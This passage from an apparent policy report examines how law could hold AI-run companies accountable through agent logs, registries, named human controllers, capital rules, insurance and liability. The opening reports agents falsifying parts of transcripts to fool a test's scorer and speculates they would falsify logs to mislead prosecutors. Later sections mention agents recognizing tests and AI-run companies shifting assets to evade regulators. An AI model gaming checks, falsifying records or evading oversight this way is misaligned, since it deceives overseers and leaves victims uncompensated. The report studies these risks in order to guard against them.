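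The logs may also be false. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system. An agent that expected a prosecutor to read its logs would have a similar motive to falsify them.

METR also had unusual cooperation from OpenAI, which invited the investigators back twice and provided more data after they pointed out gaps. A company facing criminal charges would be less helpful, and investigators might find nobody to ask at a company without owners. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish which models took part, how their reasoning changed and whether they colluded. It also reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. An AI-run company could delete its logs in that time unless the law required it to keep them.

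In some cases, though, AI logs could make a prosecutor's job easier. An AI agent may write down that a plan is illegal, as Fable 5 did with price-fixing in a simulation, whereas human executives rarely record that they are about to break the law. If a real company's agent did this and then carried out the plan, a prosecutor who found the passage would have excellent evidence that the agent had identified the plan as illegal beforehand. The court would still have to decide whether a program's reasoning can count as a company's intent when no human shared it.

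Hoel and Aguirre want to ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. A ban would preserve the chance of finding such a passage, but it would not reduce the number of logs or guarantee that they were accurate. They also suggest that developers who build opaque agents should bear more of the liability for the harm those agents cause. That would give developers a reason to keep reasoning readable, and in some cases victims could recover money without proving what the agent's reasoning was.

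Many civil claims don't depend on intent. The family with the burned kitchen could win by showing that Larkfield was careless or, in many places, only that the charger was defective. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has also prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The problem of intent is therefore most serious for crimes such as fraud, where carelessness is not enough for a conviction.

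## Registers and a responsible human

Even if a family does not have to prove intent, it still has to find somebody to sue. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of AI systems and that AIs have to be registered, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. Markovic reports that the rule would cover both companies chartered in a jurisdiction and foreign companies that operate there. Each company would have to name a person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. Each AI agent would also carry an ID, like a license plate, that links it to a human supervisor through a national registry.

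The rule for companies would outlaw Bayern's zero-member LLC and his pair of companies that own each other. It would apply to all companies, so officials would not have to decide which ones are AI-run. The agent IDs would help a victim who knows that an agent caused the harm but does not know whom it worked for.

### What real control would require

A name on a form is little proof that a person oversees the company. LoPucki found nominees with more than 4,000 companies each. Even if one of them worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else, each company would get less than half an hour a year.

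A person with real control would at least be able to stop the company. They would need the passwords and signing keys, a bank that follows their instructions over the agent's, and no side contract that obliges them to obey somebody else or resign on request. They would also need to know when to step in. If customers complain that Larkfield's chargers overheat, the complaints have to reach Dana before a charger starts a fire, and she needs time to read them.

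One person could still control a thousand AI-run companies by making rules, such as one forbidding every agent to buy chargers that lack a safety certificate. The chief executive of a supermarket chain controls thousands of shops in a similar way, by making rules and relying on managers, without visiting most of the shops. But those managers are different people, who notice different problems and sometimes refuse orders, whereas copies of one agent are likely to miss the same things, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did.

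If one person really controlled a thousand companies by making the rules for all of them, the legal case for keeping the companies separate would also be weaker, and a victim of one would have a better argument for collecting from the rest. Without that control, the person's entry in the register would be false. A law could therefore treat anyone who registers as the controller of many companies as running a single business.

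### Registering the agents

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2024) has made the fullest case for registering AI agents, in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*. A worker has to show ID to get a job, and a new business has to give the state a unique name, an address and the name of someone who can be sued. An AI agent can start trading without any of these. Hadfield would require agents to register, and would require anyone who deals with an agent to check that it has. A person or business legally responsible for the agent would also have to be disclosed in every transaction.

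Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes registration as part of a long history of governments keeping track of people and property. China's Qin dynasty began imposing surnames in the 4th century BCE, and modern states register land, cars, doctors and pesticides. The United States has no register specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots.

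*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent, its own ID, much as every aircraft has its own tail number. The ID would contain a unique identifier and attached information, starting with a description of the system, a list of past incidents involving it, and the IDs of any agents that the instance started or that started it. The company that runs the AI for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would issue the ID. Banks and phone services could ask for it before letting an agent move a large sum or call a stranger, and investigators could look it up later.

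The links between agents would be especially useful against companies that copy themselves. If Larkfield's agent started ten copies, anyone who could see one copy's ID could trace it to the original and then to the other nine, even though they work for different companies. But a user can avoid the link by starting a new session and pasting in the old agent's records, and someone who runs a model on their own machines has no provider to issue an ID.

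Chan and colleagues also warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an attacker could present another agent's ID and a user could lend one. In their example of an agent that makes scam calls through many sub-agents, they concede that the police might find the same user without IDs, through internet providers' records, but more slowly. They recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use online services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that a business that expects to deal only with agents could require IDs more easily than one that also serves other customers.

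In August 2026, a workshop of 25 people from AI companies, universities and standards bodies produced a newer design (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). Under this design, an agent would register with an independent registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. Like a license plate, the identifier would reveal little by itself, but the registry could link it to the agent's principal, the legal person the agent acts for. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, what it may do and who gave it permission. A shop selling a greeting card could skip checking the registration, while a bank could require the principal's name. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process.

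The design uses "pairwise" identifiers, which in identity systems normally means that each business an agent deals with sees a different identifier. This protects privacy but makes it harder to notice that agents are multiplying. Two suppliers cheated by Larkfield's subsidiaries could not compare identifiers to discover that Dana was behind both cases. Only the registry could see that, so it would need a duty to look for people who stand behind unusual numbers of agents.

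A bigger gap is that most of these designs trace an agent to a legal person, which can be a company. An agent working for Larkfield's sixth subsidiary could truthfully name the subsidiary as its principal, but the family already has that name from the receipt. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that today's technical systems can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Its own proposal also ties AI systems to "identified legal persons". Hoel and Aguirre's requirement of a human supervisor closes this gap, as would a register of agents linked to a reliable register of the humans behind companies.

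Checking that an AI model is registered is as important as registering it. Hadfield's 2026 article proposes penalties for commercial buyers who use an unregistered model, similar to those for employers who hire people without checking that they are allowed to work. Sellers would then register to avoid losing customers, and the state would not have to find every violation itself. Kevin Werbach's scheme, summarized in Private Law Theory's *Kevin Werbach, ‘Agents, Inc’*, would rely more on rewards. Basic registration only gives an agent a unique identifier, but the next tier adds legal protections to encourage people to join. Rewards may attract honest businesses, but an owner who wants many disposable companies would gain more from staying anonymous.

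### The Corporate Transparency Act

The United States recently tried to register the humans behind companies, then mostly stopped. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 targeted beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, whatever names are on its paperwork. From January 1, 2024, a wide range of American and foreign corporations and LLCs had to report these people to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). The law's supporters hoped the reports would expose shell companies that launder money (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*).

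The Act counted anyone who had substantial control of a company, or at least 25% of its ownership, as a beneficial owner. It excluded nominees acting "on behalf of another individual", so a company could not satisfy the law by reporting only a paid frontman. But Congress was thinking of humans hiding behind other humans, and an AI is not an individual in law, so a frontman taking instructions from software might not have fallen under the exclusion. A company with no owner and no human manager might have had nobody to report except the person who filed its papers.

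For American companies, the requirement lasted little more than a year. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026) explains that an interim rule of March 26, 2025 limited reporting to foreign companies, and a final rule made the change permanent on August 14, 2026. FinCEN will also delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business Owners* (2026). Only foreign entities still have to report, and they have to name only their foreign owners and the foreigners who filed their papers. The law firm Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* cautions that the requirement may return for domestic companies. Treasury made the change by rule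 and the Act was not repealed, so a later administration could try to reverse it.

So if Larkfield is an American company, it does not have to tell FinCEN about Dana. A company formed in the Marshall Islands that registers to do business in Delaware has to report its foreign owners. Hoel and Aguirre worry most about foreign charters, but federal law now requires less disclosure from an AI-run company formed in Delaware than from a foreign one that registers there.

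The register did not last long enough to show whether it would have caught much crime, but its end shows how hard it is to keep such a rule in place. The Treasury presented the cut as relief for millions of small businesses. Hoel and Aguirre's rule would also apply to every company because of the behavior of a few, and would probably meet the same objection. A rule for AI-run companies alone would burden fewer people, but the owners with the most to hide would say that a human runs their company.

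### False names and paid names

Britain has more experience with the accuracy of such registers. Since 2016, British companies have had to name the people with significant control over them in a public register, but for years the registry, Companies House, did not verify those names. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analyzed the register and found that five people were listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. About 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old. Hundreds of companies belonged to circular structures in which they appeared to control themselves, much like Bayern's two LLCs.

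A businessman, Kevin Brewer, tried to expose the weakness by registering a company with a government minister, Vince Cable, as a director without Cable's knowledge. He then told the authorities. In 2018 he became the first person in Britain to be successfully prosecuted for falsifying company information.

In November 2025, Britain began requiring new directors and controllers to verify their identity. These checks should stop people from listing babies or unsuspecting ministers, but they won't stop the use of nominees, who have agreed to be listed and can show their own passports. LoPucki's nominee directors could all have passed such a check.

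### Companies formed abroad

According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed elsewhere. They imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or the European Union. An American state that required such companies to have a human controller could face a legal challenge because of the internal affairs doctrine.

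A state has a stronger legal basis for regulating business within its borders. Hadfield notes that American states usually require out-of-state companies to name somebody local whom people can sue in the state's courts, and suggests a similar rule for AI agents. This would give the family with the burned kitchen someone to send court papers to. But the rule would solve only part of the problem, because the local contact would not have to control the company or know anything about its chargers.

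Requiring banks and buyers to check for a responsible human would reach further, because a foreign company that sells to Americans has to deal with some of those banks and buyers. Hoel and Aguirre also suggest updating the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body on money laundering, to cut M-corps off from banks. Neither measure would require the Marshall Islands to change its law.

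Banks would need a way to judge companies from many legal systems. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, proposes that a company should never count as better verified than the humans accountable for it, and that those humans must have valid authority to act for it. Adding more companies between the agent and the human would therefore not make a firm count as better verified. The amount of checking would depend on what the company wants to do. A firm whose human has given only an email address might be able to open a web shop but not borrow $100,000. But the checks would mostly miss small, ordinary sales, so an owner with a thousand companies could largely avoid them by keeping each company small.

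### People paid to be the accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how to stop people from taking money to be the accountable human. An owner of a thousand AI-run companies might hire one person for all of them or a different person for each. Any remedy has to make the second option expensive too.

A cap on the number of companies per person would help with this. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities will cost almost nothing to create, so owners can escape rules that apply to each entity by splitting a business into many poorly funded entities. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reprints his argument. He is writing about capital requirements, but his reasoning suggests that limits should count people instead of companies, because people are much harder to copy.

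The growth model from earlier in this report gives an idea of how strict a cap would have to be. Suppose each company makes $300 a month before paying its named human, a new company costs $1,000, and 10% of companies fail every month. Suppose also that people demand $24,000 a year to lend their names. Starting from 100 companies:

| Companies per person | Cost per company per month | Companies after a year |
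|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $0.50 | about 887 |
| 100 | $20 | about 729 |
| 10 | $200 | 100 |

If each person can be the named human for at most ten companies, the fee each company pays is high enough to stop the number of companies from growing, but with a cap of 100 the fee hardly affects growth. The result also depends on the size of the fee. If people would lend their names to ten companies for a total of $2,400 a year, each company would pay only $20 a month, and a cap of ten would work no better than a cap of 100 does in the table.

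The fee will be high only if the job is risky. Argentina's bill would make it risky by requiring a human promoter with unlimited liability as well as a human legal representative, according to The Next Web. Unlimited liability won't deter someone with no assets, so the threat of prison or a ban on running companies may matter more. A cap on companies per person would inconvenience honest people, such as a landlord who owns each building through a separate company. A more flexible rule could let people register more companies if they accept more frequent audits. Either rule would depend on registries sharing their records, since otherwise a person could reach the limit in one country and start again in another.

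Regulators could also demand proof that the named person is actively in control. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a digital token that a user issues to authorize an agent to do particular tasks. A law could make these tokens expire every month, so an agent would lose its authority unless its human renewed the token. The tokens would leave a record of who authorized what, but would not show that the person had thought about each authorization, since a nominee could renew a thousand tokens in an afternoon or give the signing key to the AI.

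A surprise test would be harder to fake. An official could phone the named human, ask what the company sells and who supplies it, and tell them to suspend its orders within an hour. Dana could probably do this for Larkfield. A nominee registered for 4,000 companies could not answer without help, although an AI could coach them during the call. Officials could test only a small sample, but they could start with people registered for many companies and treat a failed test as evidence of a false registration.

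### Blame without power

Even an honest and attentive person in the register may be unable to prevent the harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* argues that holding only humans accountable for what AI agents do would ignore a lesson from corporate law, which does not necessarily blame Walmart's shareholders when an employee goes rogue. Similarly, Dana may have given her agent sensible instructions and not known that it would choose a dangerous supplier.

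Hadfield predicted in 2024 that courts would struggle to hold people responsible for everything their agents do, because the law generally blames people for what they should have known to avoid. *Law at the Speed of AI* disagrees, arguing that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict the particular mistake. On that view, a responsible director would give such an agent only limited authority that they can revoke.

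The second argument is persuasive for an owner like Dana. She chose to use the agent, set its budget, and could have made it ask before buying from a new supplier. The argument is much weaker for an employee whose job is to be the registered supervisor. If the owner chose the agent and would dismiss anyone who interrupted it, punishing the supervisor does not deter anyone who could have prevented the fire. The owner may even benefit from having somebody else to blame.

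One answer is to match the named person's duties to what they can do. The law could punish them for failing to keep records, ignoring warnings or refusing to stop the company when told to, and make whoever takes the profits pay for the fire. If the company has human owners, the law could also require the named person to be one of them. Severe penalties for things the named person cannot prevent would drive careful people away from the job and leave it to those who do not understand the risk or have no assets to lose.

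## Penalties, liability and insurance

Naming a responsible human is useful partly because that person can go to prison or lose their own money. Hoel and Aguirre describe what could happen without one in a scenario where thousands of M-corps are registered in the Marshall Islands. In Markovic's summary, when a regulator goes after one of these companies, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many fake identities on a computer network, though here each identity is a registered company with the right to sue.

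Companies have gained many of the rights of a person over several centuries, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that an AI running a company would inherit all of them. *Human Indignity* (2018) had already described a disposable company, which it calls a "suicidal corporation". Another company creates it to achieve some goal, legal or illegal, and it then ceases to exist so that the algorithm behind it escapes responsibility.

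Hoel and Aguirre argue that when nobody can go to prison, a fine is only a cost. An M-corp can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while the people running a competing company also have to consider the risk of prison. They conclude that M-corps look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". But a high enough cost can deter a company, so the claim depends on how much the company can lose.

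### When a fine deters

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages or fines it owes. The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this changes behavior, using a model of accidents in which the people who might cause harm own less than the harm would cost. Because they can lose only what they own, they take too little care. The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to break a rule. If it cares only about money, it gains by breaking the rule when

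*G* > *p* × min(*F*, *A*)

Here *G* is the gain from breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is the fine and *A* is the company's assets. The term min(*F*, *A*) is the smaller of the fine and the assets.

In a hypothetical case, a company can gain $50,000 by breaking a rule but has a 25% chance of being fined $400,000.

| Company's assets | Chance of penalty | Expected loss | Deterred? |
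|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 or more | 25% | $100,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 25% | $50,000 | Break-even |
| $60,000 | 25% | $15,000 | No |
| $400,000 or more | 2.5% | $10,000 | No |

Suppose a company would gain $50,000 by breaking a rule and has a one-in-four chance of being fined $400,000. If it can pay the whole fine, its expected loss is $100,000, twice the gain. If it has only $60,000, its expected loss is $15,000, and raising the fine to $4 million would make no difference. The fine can deter the company only if it has at least $200,000, because a quarter of that equals the gain. Only the assets it still has when the fine arrives count, so a company that pays its profits to its owner every month may have far less to lose than its accounts once showed.

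Each tactic in the M-corp scenario raises the company's expected gain relative to its expected penalty. Lawsuits make a penalty less likely, transfers leave fewer assets to collect, and new companies keep earning the gain after the old one is gone.

Splitting a business into equal parts does not by itself make breaking the rule profitable. Suppose a business with $400,000 divides its money equally among ten companies, and each breaks the rule for a tenth of the gain. Each company expects to lose $10,000 (a quarter of its $40,000) to gain $5,000, which is as bad a bargain as before. The business does much better if it puts $10,000 into one company, lets that company break the rule for the full $50,000, and keeps the other $390,000 elsewhere, because it then expects to lose only $2,500.

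Large numbers of companies can also overwhelm a regulator. One that can finish 25 cases a year will penalize 25% of 100 rule-breaking companies but only 2.5% of 1,000. The last row of the table shows that a 2.5% risk is too small to deter even a rich company. The fine would have to be $2 million to deter it, and the company would need the money to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists have tended to treat offenders who escape detection and offenders who cannot pay as the same problem. They propose separating the two. The distinction matters here because making companies hold more money does not help an overloaded regulator handle more cases.

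The formula also makes Arbel and colleagues' claim that capable AIs will respond to penalties less reassuring. An agent that responds perfectly to incentives would obey the rule in the first row of the table and break it in the third. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who helped develop the A-corp proposal, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, because humans and AIs would then gain more from trade than from conflict. Property would give an AI something to lose, but the AI could still keep most of it in a different company from the one taking the risk.

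### How much the threat of prison adds

Prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Suppose the company that has $60,000 is owned by a human who would give up $1 million to avoid a prison term. For that owner, a 4% chance of prison is equivalent to losing another $40,000. Adding the expected fine of $15,000 brings the total to $55,000, which is more than the gain.

Critics could reply that human executives rarely go to prison either, so removing the threat of prison from AI-run companies would change little. American courts jailed only one senior Wall Street banker, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, for conduct connected to the 2008 financial crisis. The law professor Brandon Garrett found that American prosecutors charged individual employees or officers in only about a third of the criminal cases they settled with companies between 2001 and 2014.

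This objection is strongest for large companies, where many people share each decision and prosecutors struggle to show what any one of them knew. The owner of a small company usually makes the decisions personally. Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, received a 28-year prison sentence in 2015 for knowingly shipping food contaminated with salmonella. The outbreak was linked to nine deaths. Most AI-run companies would be small, so it is fairer to compare them with businesses like his. Even a low chance of prison can be enough to deter an owner, and in the invented case anything above 3.5% does so.

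An owner who knowingly orders a crime can be punished even if an AI runs the company. The threat of punishment disappears if the owner gave only a general instruction to make money and never looked at the results, or if the company has no owner. Hoel and Aguirre are therefore right about ownerless companies and about owners who deliberately avoid knowing what their companies do, but their claim is much weaker for companies whose owners stay involved.

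### Blaming the AI

Courts have so far been unwilling to let businesses avoid liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the dispute over the chatbot's refund advice, the airline had to pay a little over 800 Canadian dollars. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts. Companies are likely to try the argument again, since Schneier (2026) finds in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that AI companies regularly deny responsibility for what their systems produce. He says they treat the output as human speech when they want free-speech protection, but attribute it to the machine when somebody wants to assign blame.

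California's AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI in this way, but they can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an American court has let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, acted as the employer's agent.

These rules raise the chance of a penalty in the formula, because a defendant has fewer defenses. They don't change how much money the defendant has. AB 316 would stop Larkfield's sixth subsidiary from blaming its agent for buying the chargers that caught fire, but the company would still have only $1,000 to pay the family's judgment.

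The European Union has gone further for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. This should make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that the AI became dangerous only after the sale. If the evidence is too technical for the victim to prove the defect, or the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, a court can presume that the product was defective.

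The directive also gives victims more potential defendants. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue the importer, and if there is no importer or official representative in the EU, they can sue the business that stored and shipped the product. A family in Berlin might therefore recover the cost of its kitchen from a large warehouse company. But if one of Larkfield's subsidiaries were based in Germany and imported the chargers itself, the family might be able to sue only a company with $1,000 and a manufacturer on another continent. The directive allows governments to create compensation funds for cases where everyone liable is insolvent or no longer exists, but does not require them to.

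Purely financial losses, such as money lost to a dishonest online shop, fall outside the directive. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped some of these victims bring claims based on fault, for example against a business that used an AI carelessly. It would have let courts presume a link between the fault and what the AI did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Victims of purely financial losses now depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

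### The Ooki DAO

One American case tested whether a regulator could act against an organization that appeared to have nobody in charge. A company called bZeroX ran software for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices but lacked the registration that American law requires. In 2021 its founders handed control to a DAO, later named the Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote. One founder told the community that the founders would be unable to comply when regulators asked them to, because they had given everything away.

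The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading, settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO in September 2022. It could not find an office or a director to receive the court papers, so it delivered them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. The judge accepted this and ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together without forming a company. Nobody appeared to defend it. In June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down.

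The case shows that a court can rule against an organization that has no manager. Collecting payment may be harder, because the order was against the DAO and not against any particular voter. The case also shows why people who expect trouble would want a company charter. The CFTC argued that token holders who voted were personally liable, since an unincorporated association does not give its members limited liability. In a separate lawsuit over a theft from the same platform, a federal court in San Diego let customers argue that the token holders were partners and so each liable for all the losses. An M-corp registered as an LLC in the Marshall Islands would protect its members much better.

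### Piercing the veil

A victim who cannot collect from a company can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means holding the owner personally liable. Judges consider fraud and injustice, and whether the owner mixed personal and company money, ignored corporate formalities, or gave the company too little capital for its business.

Estimates of how often courts pierce the corporate veil range from about 20% to almost half of cases. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions found a rate of 40% overall, with 31% in tort cases, which involve injuries and other wrongs, and 42% in contract cases. In 2010 Peter Oh counted nearly 3,000 decisions and found a rate of almost half. John Matheson's 2009 study of cases in which the owner was a parent company found about 20%. These studies counted only cases that reached a written decision. Victims with hopeless claims usually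 don't sue, and owners with hopeless defenses often settle, so none of the figures gives the chance that an ordinary victim will succeed.

Larkfield's arrangement closely resembles the one in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case in which a taxi ran over a pedestrian. The owner of the taxi business had divided it among ten corporations, each with two taxis and only the $10,000 of insurance per taxi that the law required. New York's highest court rejected the pedestrian's claim against him as written. It held that owning several thinly funded companies did not by itself make him personally liable, and that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. But the court said that whether the ten companies could be made to pay for one another was a separate question from whether their owner could be made to pay.

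AI managers may weaken veil piercing further. A human fraudster with fifty companies tends to mix up their money and neglect their records, which gives the victim's lawyer evidence for piercing the veil. An AI agent can keep separate accounts and complete minutes for each company at very little cost. The main remaining ground for piercing would then be that the company had too little capital. In Thompson's sample, courts that found a company undercapitalized pierced the veil nearly three quarters of the time, so the family with the burned kitchen might still have a reasonable case against Larkfield. If Larkfield has no owner, however, piercing Larkfield's own veil would not give the family anyone else to recover from.

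Courts also pierce the veil one case at a time, years after the harm, so piercing adds only part of the owner's wealth to the assets in the formula. If the owner of the company with $60,000 can pay the rest of the $400,000 fine, and the regulator has a 20% chance of piercing the veil after it wins, the expected loss rises from $15,000 to $32,000, which is still below the gain.

### Minimum capital

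Lawmakers could require every AI-run company to hold a minimum sum before it starts trading, which would directly raise the assets in the formula. In the invented case, a requirement of $200,000 would remove the gain from breaking the rule.

A smaller requirement may be enough to prevent accidents. Suppose Larkfield's sixth subsidiary can save $200 by choosing the cheap supplier, which adds ten percentage points to the chance of a fire. If the subsidiary has only $1,000 to lose, its expected loss rises by $100, so it chooses the cheap supplier. If it has more than $2,000, its expected loss rises by more than the $200 saving, so it chooses the safe one. But $2,000 would not pay for a $60,000 kitchen, so a requirement large enough to make companies careful can still leave victims to bear almost all of their losses.

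The main drawback of minimum asset requirements is the burden on honest small businesses. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that these requirements can improve decisions about whether to start a risky activity and how carefully to do it, but can also keep out people with little money whose activity would be worthwhile. At an interest rate of 5%, having to hold $200,000 unused costs a company $10,000 a year. That would close an AI-run newsletter that earns $8,000 a year and can hardly hurt anyone, so the required amount would have to vary with the risk.

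Keeping out companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause is sometimes the right policy. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh changed Shavell's model so that people influence how large the harm is instead of how likely it is. They found that a complete ban on judgment-proof participants can then be the best rule. Their model may apply to an AI-run company if its agent can decide within minutes to sell a doubtful product to 50,000 people instead of 50.

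Requiring each company to set aside money works well against multiplying companies, provided that small ones are not exempt, because splitting a business multiplies the amount required. At $200,000 each, a thousand companies would need $200 million. But money in a company's own account is easy to move, so the law would have to put it out of the agent's reach. For example, it could make the company buy a bond from an insurer or leave the money with a court, as many American states already do with building contractors and car dealers.

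Europe's experience suggests that a capital rule tied to the place of registration would not last. In the 1990s a Danish couple formed a company in England to avoid Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner, though they planned to trade only in Denmark. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register their branch. Many German businesses then formed English companies to avoid Germany's €25,000 minimum, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only €1. LoPucki predicted that jurisdictions would compete in the same way to register AI-run companies. A country can avoid this competition by requiring the bond from every company that sells to its residents, wherever the company was formed, and by making banks and sales platforms check that the company has one.

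### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can provide $60,000 for the family without requiring the subsidiary to hold $60,000. If unsafe chargers cause a fire in 11% of cases and safe ones in 1%, an insurer would need premiums of about $6,600 and $600 to cover its expected payments. A subsidiary that pays its own premium would spend $200 on the safer supplier to save $6,000.

Insurance has to be compulsory because thinly funded companies have little reason to buy it. Shavell showed in 1986 that insurance is a bad bargain for anyone who could not pay full damages, since part of the premium covers losses the victim would otherwise bear. Without insurance, the sixth subsidiary has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 even if it uses the safe supplier, so it will not pay $600 to avoid that risk.

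The example works only if the insurer knows which supplier the subsidiary uses. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge everyone the same premium, and the subsidiary keeps the $200 it saves by being careless. The subsidiary also no longer risks its own $1,000, because the insurer pays. Shavell found in 2005 that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their care, and less careful when they cannot.

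AI-run companies are in some ways easier to observe than human-run ones. An insurer could read an agent's logs, or give a copy of the agent a thousand test purchases and count how often it picks a dangerous supplier. Nobody can test a human manager this way. But an agent may recognize that it is being tested, as models often did in Andon Labs' simulations, and its owner can change its instructions after the test.

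Copies also create a problem for insurers. Insurance depends on accidents happening mostly at different times, so that premiums from the many customers without claims cover the few with them. If a thousand companies run copies of one agent, they may all buy the same faulty charger in the same week. A thousand claims of $60,000 would total $60 million, while premiums of $600 each would raise only $600,000. Insurers would have to limit how many copies they cover or charge much more. Some insurers are already cautious, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

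Insurance is least effective against the deliberate rule-breaking in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario. Policies usually exclude intentional wrongdoing, and many places do not allow insurance against fines. A company that plans to break the law could therefore buy the required policy and still stand to lose the same amount as it would without one, though the insurer might become suspicious and cancel. The required coverage can also be too low, as in the Walkovszky case, where the legal minimum fell far short of covering a serious injury. Legislators would need to raise the required amount regularly.

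### Liability of parent and sister companies

Group liability lets victims collect from money the group already has, whereas minimum capital and insurance bring new money into each company. If the law made all companies under the same control pay one another's fines and damages, the business that kept $390,000 out of its risky company would again expect to lose $100,000 for a gain of $50,000. Moving assets to a sister company would not protect them, because the sister would owe the debt too.

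The amount of money in the group limits the benefit. Dana put $20,000 into Larkfield, which gave half of it to ten subsidiaries. If the group still has all of that money, the family could collect at most $20,000 instead of $1,000, which would cover only a third of the repair bill.

European competition law already works roughly like this, treating a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking and basing the maximum fine on the whole group's worldwide sales. Since a 2021 judgment against a Spanish truck company, victims of a cartel can also sue a subsidiary for what its parent did, if the two businesses are connected. American courts are more hesitant. In 2008 the Texas Supreme Court held that operating as a single business was not enough to make one company liable for another's debts.

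Making companies in a group liable for each other's debts would also prevent honest uses of separate companies. A firm that wants to build a risky power station could no longer protect its other businesses, so it might not build it. A bank lending to one company would have to investigate all the others. These drawbacks are smaller if the rule covers only fines and injuries to people who never chose to deal with the group, such as neighbors hurt in a kitchen fire. Unlike a bank, they can't check the company's accounts beforehand.

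Proving which companies belong together would be the hardest part. Common ownership is the easiest test, but it fails if each company has a different nominee owner or if the companies own one another. Using the same AI model is not enough, because unrelated companies may rent the same one. Better evidence would be that the same person or program set the agents' goals, that one account paid for all the companies, or that the companies give each other money and get little in return. A law could require companies with these connections to prove they are independent, so that the victim doesn't have to prove they are linked.

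Most American states already let creditors recover assets that a debtor moved to avoid paying, usually for up to four years after the transfer. But the creditor has to trace the assets and bring a claim against whoever received them. This may take months, and an AI agent can move the money again in minutes. Group liability avoids some of this work because it does not matter which company in the group holds the money, but the victim still has to find assets in a country where a court can seize them.

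### Strict liability for owners or deployers

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. Lawmakers could apply it to the owner of an AI-run company or to the deployer, meaning the person or business that puts an agent to work. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls strict liability for deployers a "live" question.

Strict liability differs from unlimited liability, which makes owners pay from their own money and so increases the assets available for compensation. Strict liability makes it easier for the victim to win, which raises the chance of a penalty. If the law made only the subsidiary strictly liable, the family would win faster but still collect only $1,000. Strict liability for deployers has the same result if the subsidiary is legally the deployer, so the rule has to apply to Dana to have much effect.

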